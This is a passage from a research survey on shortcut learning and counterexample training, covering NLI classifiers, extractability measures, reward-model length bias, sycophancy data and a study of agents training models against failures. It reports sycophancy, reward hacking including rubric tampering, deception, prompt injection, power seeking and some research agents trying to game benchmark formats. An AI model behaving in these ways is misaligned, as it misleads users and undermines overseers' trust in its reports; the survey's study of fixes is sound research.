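Asking people to relabel the edits avoids this circularity. Polyjuice, a generator based on GPT-2, makes changes such as adding a negation without aiming for a particular label, so it was designed for use with human labelers. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, tested generated edits without having people check the labels. They had Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, an open model, edit posts for sexism and hate speech detection, and assumed that every edit had the opposite label. For each source of edits, they trained RoBERTa on the same amount of data and tested it on several outside datasets.

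For hate speech, models trained on human edits performed best on average, followed by those trained on ChatGPT's edits. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Polyjuice's and Flan-T5's edits did poorly on both tasks. Much of this is because many machine edits failed to change the label. In a manual check of 100 edits from each program for each task, ChatGPT's edits failed in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech, while the failure rate for the other two programs together was about 80%. Flan-T5, for example, changed the claim that men are "more willing to take risks than women" to the claim that they are "less willing", which is still a sexist generalization.

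The failures often came from changing too little. On average, Polyjuice changed fewer than two words or punctuation marks per post and Flan-T5 changed 2.6. ChatGPT changed 12 to 14, more than the human editors did. People had already vetted the human edits, so the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT writes worse edits or only needs someone to remove the bad ones. Sen and colleagues recommend a manual check either way. ChatGPT at the time used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, but *iFlip* reported the same problem in 2026.

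The value of editing also depends on whether anyone still needs the trained classifier. When Sen and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few examples and asked it to label the posts itself, it often beat the fine-tuned models. But it did badly on a recent sexism dataset, which suggests that it may have seen the older test sets during training.

Even edits with correct labels can leave out cases that matter. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, analyze edits that keep the label and change a spurious feature to teach a model to ignore that feature. Their example is predicting whether a product review is helpful, which should not depend on the reviewer's opinion of the product. In it, 90% of reviewers are sincere and write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The other 10% are sarcastic and write positively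 about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like.

Suppose an editor has to rewrite a positive review as if the reviewer had the opposite opinion. If likes and dislikes are equally common, there is a 90% chance that the reviewer is sincere, so the editor writes a negative review. Otherwise, the reviewer is being sarcastic and dislikes the product, and the rewritten review would be neutral. An editor who always assumes the most likely case will never write a neutral version, so the model learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike but doesn't learn to treat neutral ones the same way.

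Mouli and colleagues prove that edits made this way don't, in general, make a model ignore the spurious feature completely. This holds whether people or programs make the edits, and collecting more edits of the same kind would not help. They propose giving editors several possible contexts for each text, or choosing the context at random according to how likely it is, so that some edits cover the rarer cases.

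## What decides how many counterexamples are enough

The number of counterexamples doesn't by itself decide whether they work. Adding 405 pairs with swapped subjects and objects improved BERT on relative clauses, which those pairs didn't contain, but 20,000 number comparisons left it failing on number ranges it hadn't seen. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) examined whether the outcome depends on how hard the intended feature is for the model to detect. Building on this, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) predicted in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a model's choice depends on how easily it can extract the intended feature compared with the shortcut, and on how often the training data separates the two.

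### Measuring how easily a model extracts a feature

A feature here is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as complete word overlap or a verb that agrees with its subject. Both studies measure a feature's difficulty by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the labels "present" and "absent" to someone who already has the inputs.

The calculation divides the labeled examples into blocks of increasing length. There is no trained classifier for the first block, so each label in it costs one bit, as a coin toss would. A classifier trained on the first block then predicts the labels in the next, and retraining on all earlier blocks precedes each later one. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. In total,

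MDL = number of examples in the first block + sum of −log₂ p over all later examples.

A correct label costs 0.0145 bits at a probability of 0.99, 1 bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. If a feature is easy and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 from the second block on, the MDL is 100 + 900 × 0.0145 = 113 bits. If the classifier is still guessing in the second block and reaches only 0.9 in the third, the MDL is 100 + 300 + 600 × 0.152 = 491 bits. MDL therefore reflects both how quickly a learner finds a regularity and how accurate it becomes, as *What they do when in doubt* (2020) points out.

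Lovering and colleagues divide the shortcut's MDL by that of the intended feature and call the result relative extractability. A value above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract than the shortcut. If the shortcut were the easy feature in this example and the intended feature were the hard one, relative extractability would be 113 / 491 = 0.23.

### A toy task with two kinds of counterexample

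Jha and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to classify sequences of ten numbers. The correct label was 1 if the sequence contained a certain pattern and 0 otherwise. The shortcut was to look for the number 2. At first, half of the 200,000 training sequences contained both the pattern and a 2, and the other half contained neither, so the shortcut was always right.

The researchers used four patterns of different difficulty. Lovering and colleagues repeated the task with a nearly identical network, so the table gives each pattern's MDL in both studies. The shortcut's MDL was about 400 bits.

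| Intended pattern | Example | MDL in bits, 2020 | MDL in bits, 2021 | Relative extractability, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 | 290 | 1.26 |
| Starts with a duplicate | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 | 176,000 | 0.002 |
| First number equals last | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 | 398,000 | 0.001 |
| Duplicate anywhere | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 | 242,000 | 0.001 |

The studies disagree about which pattern is hardest, so small differences in MDL don't mean much, but both show a large gap between the 1 pattern and the other three. Some MDL values exceed the 200,000 bits that guessing would require. Lovering and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on the short early blocks overfit, which makes their predictions worse than guessing.

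Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 counterexamples of each of two kinds: sequences with only the 2, labeled 0, and sequences with only the pattern, labeled 1. They tried every combination of ten amounts of each kind, which took 1,191 training runs. The test sequences used different numbers from the training sequences, so a model couldn't pass by memorizing particular duplicates.

For the easiest pattern, the network learned the right rule from about ten counterexamples, which were sequences with only the 2, even though sequences with both features outnumbered them 10,000 to one. When the pattern was a duplicate anywhere in the sequence, even equal numbers of the two kinds of sequence were not enough. After 100,000 sequences with only the 2, the network had stopped relying on the 2 but mostly failed to use the pattern instead. It learned the right rule only in some of the runs that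 also had a very large number of sequences with only the pattern.

Each kind of counterexample mainly helped with test cases of its own kind. In a regression across all the runs, adding sequences with the 2 but without the pattern clearly improved accuracy on such sequences. It had no significant effect on accuracy for sequences with the pattern but without the 2. So a model can stop relying on a shortcut without learning the skill meant to replace it.

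Adding only a few counterexamples could also do harm. As the researchers added up to about 2,000 sequences with only the pattern, or 1% of the data, accuracy rose on sequences that had the pattern but stayed flat or fell on those that didn't. The network seems to have switched from one crude rule to another by answering 1 more often when a sequence had no 2. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of sequence only when the researchers added more counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they retrained BERT, which began to reject valid inferences along with invalid ones.

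In NLI, the sequences with only the 2 correspond to non-entailment pairs with overlap, which a program can generate from templates. The sequences with only the pattern correspond to entailment pairs without overlap, which Jha and colleagues expect would need human writers. But complete overlap is so rare in MNLI that nearly all its entailment pairs already lack it. Correcting the overlap rule in MNLI should therefore be easier in this respect than the toy task suggests.

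### The same prediction for pretrained models

Lovering and colleagues tested whether relative extractability also predicts how many counterexamples BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 need. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers used templates to build 20 datasets, each pairing a grammatical rule with a shortcut.

One rule is that words like "ever" need a suitable context, such as a preceding "no", as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The shortcut is to accept any sentence with a negation word. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a counterexample because it contains "not", but in a position that doesn't license "ever".

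Each dataset started with 2,000 sentences on which the rule and the shortcut agreed. Lovering and colleagues then introduced counterexamples at rates of 0.1% (about two sentences), 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. For each model and dataset, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model performed almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99.

The models needed fewer counterexamples when the rule was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required rate of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models often learned it without any counterexamples, although the shortcut fit the training data just as well.

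BERT and T5 could learn all 20 rules when the researchers tested each rule by itself, so they failed on the mixed data because an easy shortcut hid the rule, not because they couldn't detect it. Min and colleagues had two hypotheses, that BERT lacks the grammar or that it merely fails to use it, and this result makes the difference between them look like a matter of degree. For example, BERT might represent passives, but too weakly for a few hundred counterexamples to make it use that representation.

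The correlations are less surprising than they look, because a rule's MDL comes close to measuring how fast the model learns from counterexamples. To compute it, Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model to tell sentences that obey the rule from counterexamples that have only the shortcut. The counterexamples in the fine-tuning data have to teach the same distinction. Anyone who wants to use the measure also needs a supply of counterexamples already. Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability causes the choice. They suggest testing this by first training a model on a task such as parsing, which might make grammatical features easier to extract, and then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

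Later work supports the general idea but doesn't settle on one way to measure it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes image models that relied on a less predictive feature because its relation to the label was simpler. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the MDL ratio to GPT-2 and extends the finding to reinforcement learning. But *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that the measure is hard to apply when a model learns only from examples in its prompt, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) says researchers still don't agree on what makes a feature simple.

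### Counting the counterexamples in MNLI

Extractability is only half of the account. The other half, how often the data separates the two features, depends on what the training set already contains. McCoy and colleagues' count leaves 128 counterexamples in MNLI that the negation shortcut can't explain. Adding 405 swapped pairs gives

(128 + 405) / 128 = 4.2,

so an addition of about 0.1% of the data roughly quadruples the counterexamples that matter. The table applies the same calculation to all three of Min and colleagues' doses. The last column uses Tu and colleagues' count of 727, which doesn't exclude pairs that negation could explain.

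| Added pairs | Share of MNLI | Increase, starting from 128 | Increase, starting from 727 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.03% | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 405 | 0.10% | 4.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,215 | 0.31% | 10.5 times | 2.7 times |

This is only an illustration. McCoy and colleagues counted the counterexamples among all 392,702 training pairs, but Min and colleagues report a training set of 297,000, and nobody has counted those in the smaller set. The last column also shows how much the result depends on how one matches words.

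Counterexamples' share of the whole training set can also be misleading. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, half of the initial sentences supported the shortcut, so a counterexample rate of 0.1% meant about one for every 500 supporting examples. In MNLI, by McCoy and colleagues' count, adding 405 pairs would mean about one counterexample for every three supporting pairs. This might explain why such a small addition had a large effect on BERT. But if BERT follows a looser rule about high overlap, many more pairs support that rule, and the ratio of counterexamples to supporting pairs is lower.

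It also matters which rule the added examples contradict. Rozen and colleagues' 20,000 examples contained no counterexamples to memorizing how the 20 numbers in the training range compare, and a larger sample from the same range would not have added any.

Jha and colleagues can't say whether the number of counterexamples or their share of the data matters more, because they always started from 200,000 examples, so 2,000 counterexamples always meant 1%. Separating the two would require keeping the number of counterexamples fixed while varying the size of the original dataset.

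### Learning from exceptions already in the data

Tu and colleagues showed that pretrained models need the counterexamples in MNLI to do well on HANS. They also examined a case where such examples didn't help, in which the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the training set, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), questions made of the same words nearly always have the same meaning. A challenge set called PAWS contains exceptions, such as the pair "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

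QQP has 364,000 pairs, of which 247 are exceptions of this kind. After training on QQP, BERT scored 36% on PAWS and the base version of RoBERTa scored 43%, both worse than guessing between the two labels. A BERT model without pretraining scored 41%, so pretraining gave little or no advantage, whereas it had helped a great deal on HANS.

Tu and colleagues suspected that the PAWS distinction takes more examples to learn, so they fine-tuned models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each challenge set. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach 90% even with the full sample. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. Accuracy on PAWS also fell as sentences became longer or more complex. This fits the extractability account, although they didn't measure MDL. HANS is also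 easy partly because its examples come from a few templates.

The types of counterexamples mattered too. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI were of the lexical overlap type. Across valid and invalid inferences, BERT scored 76% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but only 59% on the constituent part and 53% on the subsequence part.

The researchers then trained BERT on QQP and three NLI datasets at once to see whether related data would help it learn more from the few exceptions in QQP. They also removed examples from QQP or MNLI to find the source of any gain.

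| Training data | BERT's accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| QQP alone | 36.1% |
| QQP and NLI data | 45.9% |
| The same, without 228 random QQP pairs | 44.3% |
| The same, without 228 counterexamples in QQP | 38.2% |
| The same, without 727 random MNLI pairs | 45.0% |
| The same, without 727 counterexamples in MNLI | 44.3% |

Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP, less than 0.1% of that dataset, eliminated most of the gain, while removing those in MNLI made little difference. The NLI data evidently made the counterexamples in QQP more useful, as pretraining had done for those in MNLI, rather than supplying the missing ones. However, accuracy stayed below 50%, so the shortcut remained dominant.

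### Learning a rule or memorizing exceptions

A model can also fit counterexamples without learning anything general from them. BERT has 110 million parameters, enough to memorize 128 sentence pairs as exceptions and still answer "entailment" for every other pair with complete overlap. Its training error would be just as low as if it had learned the grammar, so low training error, even on the counterexamples, is no evidence of a repair.

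Tu and colleagues tracked how BERT learned the exceptions over 20 passes through MNLI. For this analysis, they counted every non-entailment pair with at least 80% overlap as an exception. The training error on ordinary examples fell quickly, but the error on these pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Accuracy on similar pairs from MNLI's development set and on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass, so BERT must have learned something that applied to new cases rather than only memorizing the training pairs. After that, the training error continued to fall while accuracy on new exceptions leveled off, so BERT may have memorized the harder training exceptions.

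Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stopped improving after about three to five passes through the training data, while accuracy on the exceptions was still rising. Someone who stops training then may conclude that there were too few counterexamples, when more training on them would have been enough. Liu and colleagues' stopping rule for inoculation could lead to the same mistake.

Tu and colleagues leave open why pretrained models don't simply memorize the exceptions. One possible answer is description length. Memorizing takes more information with each added exception, whereas a general rule takes the same amount however many cases it covers. A rule that is easy to extract would therefore take less information than memorizing after a few exceptions, and a difficult one only after many. This would explain why the number of counterexamples needed varies so much, but neither Tu and colleagues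 nor Lovering and colleagues tested it as an explanation for memorizing.

### Removing an artificial marker from an image classifier

Planting a shortcut allows a more controlled test of how many counterexamples are enough, because the researchers know what the model should ignore. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After 30 passes through the normal photographs, they continued training with a 4-by-4-pixel marker in the lower right corner of every automobile picture.

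The classifier came to depend on the marker. Its accuracy on automobiles without the marker was 48.3%. The researchers also added the marker to 9,000 test pictures of other things and measured sensitivity, the share of predictions that changed. Sensitivity was 0.335, compared with 0.012 before the classifier was trained on pictures with the marker.

To correct this, they trained the classifier further with 10, 50 or 200 selected pictures. About half showed other classes with the marker and had the correct label. The rest showed automobiles without the marker. One control used the same pictures and labels without the marker, and another used random pictures. In every condition, each of the five training passes also included 5,000 other training pictures. The table gives averages over five independently trained classifiers.

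| Selected pictures | Fall in sensitivity, with marker | Fall, same pictures without marker | Fall, random pictures | Sensitivity left after training with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.198 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.101 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.058 |

The falls in the control groups hardly changed with the dose, so they probably came from the additional ordinary training. The effect of the marked pictures is the difference between their fall and the matched control's, which was 0.050, 0.146 and 0.199 at the three doses. About 25 marked pictures had nearly three quarters of the effect of 100. At the middle dose, which the researchers chose in advance as the main test, the fall was larger with the marked pictures than with the control in all five classifiers. Even at the largest dose, the classifiers still depended on the marker to some extent.

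So few pictures may have been enough because the classifier had already learned to recognize automobiles. In related runs with the same procedure, its accuracy on automobiles was about 90% before the marker appeared. The intended features were therefore probably easy to extract, and Jha and colleagues' account predicts that a few counterexamples will work in that case.

At the dose of 50, accuracy on automobiles also rose, from 48.3% to 80.5%. We can't credit all of this gain to the counterexamples, because the selected pictures also included automobiles without the marker, from which the model could learn the class directly. The control group was trained on the same automobiles, but Zhang and colleagues don't report its accuracy on that class.

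After the correction, they tested only the marker used in training, at the same size, position and strength. They had tried two other strengths, but only in preliminary runs to choose the marker's strength. The experiment shows that the correction carried over to new pictures with the same marker. It doesn't show whether the classifier would also ignore a marker in another corner or of another shape, so the correction may have removed only its reliance on this particular marker.

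Zhang and colleagues' other correction experiment did test for effects beyond the targeted error. A program searched a simulated landscape for the best region and settled on a good one, although a remote region was better. The researchers analyzed 19 runs with this mistake, each based on 332 observations. Adding five accurate observations from near the better region corrected the ranking of the two regions in all 19 runs, while adding ten from random locations corrected it in none. But the program's predictions for the rest of the landscape didn't improve as much.

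## Targeted counterexamples in large language models and reward models

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers that choose between two or three labels. Current language models write answers, and developers train them partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Those judgments can also teach shortcuts. If people usually pick the longer answer, or the one that agrees with them, a model can do well in training by writing long or agreeable answers. Researchers have again tried to correct this with examples where the shortcut fails.

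### Six counterexamples among 650

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind on reward models in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train the model that talks to users, so that model can pick up the reward model's shortcuts. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, to pick which of two responses follows an instruction better.

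They built 69 pairs of datasets, each with a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. Some pairs change only the subject. For example, after fine-tuning on Python programming problems, the model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Other pairs test whether the model learned a particular wrong rule. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model often preferred a disobedient response if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. In the length test, the better response was always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data, so a model that picks the shorter response would get everything right in training and everything wrong in the test.

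Inability doesn't explain most of these failures. When Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 650 examples from the target data, accuracy was close to 100% for most targets. They then kept the total at 650 and replaced a small share of the source examples with target examples. For most of the combinations they tested, six target examples completely changed how the model generalized. One of these was a test of whether the model prefers responses that agree with the user. On the length test, the model still preferred short responses when 10% of its training data, or 65 examples, contradicted that rule. (The paper also lists the long-response dataset among those where six examples were enough, apparently by mistake.)

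Clymer and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the counterexamples instead of giving up the length rule. With 5% target examples, its training loss fell to essentially zero, so it had learned to label about 32 counterexamples correctly. It still applied the rule to new cases. Tu and colleagues had raised the same possibility for BERT, and a model with 30 billion parameters can memorize far more than BERT can.

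The source data probably matters as well. At the 10% dose, 585 of the 650 examples still supported the length rule. Length is also very easy for a model to detect, which on Lovering and colleagues' account raises the number of counterexamples needed. In the agreement test, the other 644 examples were general instructions and exam questions that probably contained little evidence for or against siding with the user, so six counterexamples could be enough to change whether the model did so.

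These quick successes may be narrow fixes. The six examples came from the same dataset as the test, and Clymer and colleagues note that the right answers in their sycophancy datasets are associated with specific prompts. A model could learn to recognize those prompts without learning anything about flattery in general. But the alternatives they tried, which used only source data, did poorly. On 6 of 15 especially hard combinations, even the best of these methods did about as well as guessing, or worse.

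The study also found wrong preferences that the fine-tuning data doesn't seem to explain. The models' choices often matched those of a rule that picks the response that is more predictable under the original language model. LLaMA-30B matched the rule's choice on 70% of target examples but gave the right answer on only 66%. If the model had learned the rule from the source data, it should have shared more of the rule's mistakes where the rule worked better in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. Some shortcuts may therefore come from pretraining. If so, counting the counterexamples in a fine-tuning set, as McCoy and colleagues did for MNLI, would miss part of what supports them. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, larger models did no better on average on the tests for wrong rules.

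### Training data against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to favor, even if it is wrong. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied it in Google's PaLM models (8 to 540 billion parameters) and in Flan-PaLM, the versions further trained to follow instructions. Each test prompt gave the user's view on a question about politics, philosophy or language research and asked for the model's view. Instruction training made the smallest model repeat the user's view 26.0% more often. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training data doesn't distinguish users' opinions from their instructions, so the model learns to follow both.

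They also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt contained no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected the sums almost every time. When the user claimed to agree with the sum, all the models tended to switch to the wrong answer.

To correct this, Wei and colleagues took labeled examples from 17 public datasets and turned them into true or false claims. A sentiment dataset might label "this movie is great" as positive, which gives the true claim that the sentence is positive and the false claim that it isn't. A program then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim. In one example, a 69-year-old linguistics professor disagrees that "this movie is great" is positive, and the model should still agree with the claim. The user's opinion is unrelated to the truth, so if users agree and disagree equally often, a model that copies them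 will be right only about half the time.

This works only if the model can tell which claims are true. Otherwise the right answers look random to it, and it may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. The researchers therefore showed each model 100,000 claims without the opinions and removed those it got wrong. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM was almost perfect on the false sums after training on filtered data, but behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data. The counterexamples depended on knowledge the model already had, much as in Min and colleagues' missed connection hypothesis for BERT.

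The final training mixture had five parts new data to one part original instruction data. Training took 1,000 steps, or about six hours on 512 chips for the largest model. The models then repeated users' views on the opinion questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. All but the smallest also rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user said. Performance on two general benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, did not fall.

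Both tests go beyond the training data, which had no arithmetic and no questions without a right answer. But every sum in the arithmetic test was false, so a model that always disagreed would get a perfect score. A test on only one half of HANS has the same weakness. Wei and colleagues tried true sums in preliminary work but dropped them because the models couldn't reliably recognize them as true, even when no user gave an opinion. After the training, the smallest model agreed with every false sum.

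The opinion questions are a fairer test, and they showed modest gains. In the smallest model, the training lowered agreement with the user by 8.8%, about a third of the increase that instruction training had caused (if both figures are percentage points, as they appear to be). The test prompts also used the same format as the training data, in which users introduce themselves, state a view and offer lettered choices. Wei and colleagues say they don't know whether the results extend to other formats.

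*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested later versions of this method on a different kind of conversation. In the study, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods against ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on Wei and colleagues' data. One recipe in the agents' shared notes trains the model to answer a question asked with pressure from the user as it would answer the same question without pressure. Each pair of questions varies the cue for the shortcut, which is the pressure, while the answer stays the same. Kaushik and colleagues' editors instead changed the answer and tried to keep the cue.

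The agents tried to raise a model's scores on several sycophancy benchmarks. They never saw the held-out test, which used questions with false assumptions and users who push back over several turns. The method with the best benchmark score also beat the untrained model on this test. This is better evidence of transfer than Wei and colleagues had, because the test conversations take a different form.

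The remaining problem was still large, however. Chen and colleagues measure progress on a benchmark as

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. They combine benchmarks with a geometric mean, which stays low if any one of them improves little. For example, closing 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps gives 17%, compared with 34% for an ordinary average. In the runs they used to compare versions of their system on sycophancy, the complete version closed 23% and 29% of the gap by this measure.

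Benchmark scores alone can be misleading. In an extra run, the agents could use only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel. The winning method for sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary runs, but worse in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor.

### Reward models that prefer long answers

Developers can also correct the reward model before its scores influence the chat model. *RRM* by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tries to remove every shortcut that doesn't depend on the question, including length, bold type and stock phrases. The preferred answer was longer in about 60% of the 700,000 preference pairs in their training data, so a model could do better than chance by choosing the longer answer.

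Each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers add both answers from each of two other randomly chosen prompts, which gives six answers per prompt and 15 possible comparisons.

| Comparison for one prompt | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Its own preferred and rejected answers | 1 | The original preference |
| One of its own answers and a borrowed one | 8 | Its own answer wins |
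| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie |

Under its own prompt, each answer beats four borrowed ones. As a borrowed answer under two other prompts, it loses four times. Whatever feature an answer has, that feature therefore wins and loses equally often in the eight comparisons with a clear winner. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original comparisons and 50% of these, its overall rate is

(0.6 + 8 × 0.5) / 9 = 51%.

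Nobody has to name the feature beforehand, which was also the attraction of edited pairs.

Many of the added comparisons are so easy that a model would learn little from them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million of roughly 4.9 million. If the ordinary model relied on length, it would tend to fail when the off-topic answer was longer, so the filter would select counterexamples to the model's shortcuts. In the resulting data, preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones, which fits this explanation.

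Training on the added comparisons isn't guaranteed to remove every causal effect of such features on the model's preference, although the researchers claim to prove that it does. A model could learn to choose the on-topic answer when only one fits the prompt, and the longer answer when both do. The added comparisons don't rule this out, because none of them has two on-topic answers. In practice, though, a reward model mostly compares on-topic answers.

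The experiments are more convincing than the proof because they do test that case. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data, then trained an ordinary reward model and a corrected one on this data. Each model then picked the best of 8 or 64 answers to the same prompt, some of which began with the phrase. The corrected model picked those answers less often than the ordinary one, so what it learned from off-topic answers carried over, at least partly, to choices between on-topic ones.

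The results on length provide similar evidence. The researchers used both reward models to select answers from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model, or to train it with DPO, a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The table shows how often the resulting answers beat GPT-4's, with and without a statistical adjustment for length.

| Use of the reward model | Adjusted win rate, ordinary | Adjusted win rate, corrected | Plain win rate, ordinary | Plain win rate, corrected | Characters per answer, ordinary | Characters per answer, corrected |
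|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 8 | 36.9% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 3,072 | 1,770 |
| Pick the best of 64 | 40.5% | 62.8% | 57.6% | 63.0% | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| DPO training | 33.5% | 52.5% | 41.1% | 43.3% | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The answers became much shorter without losing quality by either measure. With DPO, the adjusted win rate rose by 19 points and the plain one by only about 2. Much of the gain therefore comes from matching the old quality in fewer words. ODIN, a rival method that corrects only for length, reached an adjusted win rate of 48.3%, achieving more than three quarters of the same gain. It is unclear, then, how much the general method adds by also correcting shortcuts that nobody has named.

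Results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, were mixed. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that features unrelated to the prompt matter less in math and coding. That would explain why reasoning accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell. The corrected model also trained on 2.4 million examples, while the ordinary one trained on 700,000. The main comparison has no control trained on 2.4 million ordinary pairs. The results for the planted phrase and the shorter answers are better evidence that the correction worked than the overall score is, since more data of the same kind would presumably have kept the preference for length.

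*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a method closer to the editing experiments with classifiers. Crome uses two kinds of machine-written examples. The first kind teaches the reward model to respond to what makes an answer better, and the second teaches it to ignore features that don't. Like the method that borrows answers, Crome doesn't require a list of shortcuts. The study reports better results than strong baselines on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models rely on spurious features. It also reports better answers when a reward model picks the best of several. If the first kind of example covers only some of what makes an answer good, Crome could have the problem that Joshi and He found with incomplete edits.

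### Reward hacking and new forms of the same failure

A preference for long answers in a reward model gives the chat model a chance to engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what people wanted. More serious cases include changing the rubric that determines the score. Reward hacking was among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues had their agents correct. (Inoculation prompting, despite its name, doesn't use counterexamples.)

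Chen and colleagues chose each held-out test so that the failure has the same cause as in the training benchmarks but occurs in a different setting. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate failures, and expect a fix for one to work only on other cases of the same failure. This is close to testing the same shortcut in a new form, although some held-out tests differ more from the training benchmarks than others.

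| Failure | Benchmarks the agents tried to improve | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Questions with an exploitable reward, and rubric tampering | Text adventures where reward conflicts with ethics |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK, a test of lying under pressure | DeceptionBench, with other incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Attacks in ordinary text prompts | Attacks on a model that uses tools |
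| Power seeking | Text adventures and InstrumentalEval | Other games from the same collection |

The agents never saw benchmark questions or answers, and a monitor rejected training data copied from the benchmark. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For all ten failures, the method with the best benchmark score also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

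Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and looks for bad behavior. They chose which methods to test this way partly by held-out scores, without using any Petri results. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns. For the small models, this is fairly good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the benchmarks' formats, since the Petri scenarios shared none of them.

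Variety again seems to have helped. When the agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize, whereas the main experiments used three to five benchmarks from different sources. Larger training sets did not improve scores. Both findings agree with the older work on classifiers, in which more examples of one kind often added little. Some agents also deliberately tried to produce a patch. Among 1,601 methods, the researchers found ten attempts to write training data that copied a benchmark's format, and none of them reached the top three in its group.

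The comparison with an untrained model does not show how much the particular methods mattered. The same amount of generic safety training might also have improved the held-out scores, as generic images did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

Training also seems to have made the models less capable. The reported method for reward hacking lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems by 10 points. For all ten failures, the models became worse at following precise instructions, with losses of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because each loss was within the margin of error, but their tests could reliably detect only losses above about 11 to 13 points. If the ten results were independent, all of them would fall by chance about once in a thousand times. Some runs started from the same model, so the results aren't quite independent, but chance is still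 unlikely to explain all ten losses.

These experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. That is a small number of examples, but the early version had already had some alignment training. The agent also chose its data using the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score, so the trial provides little evidence about unfamiliar failures.

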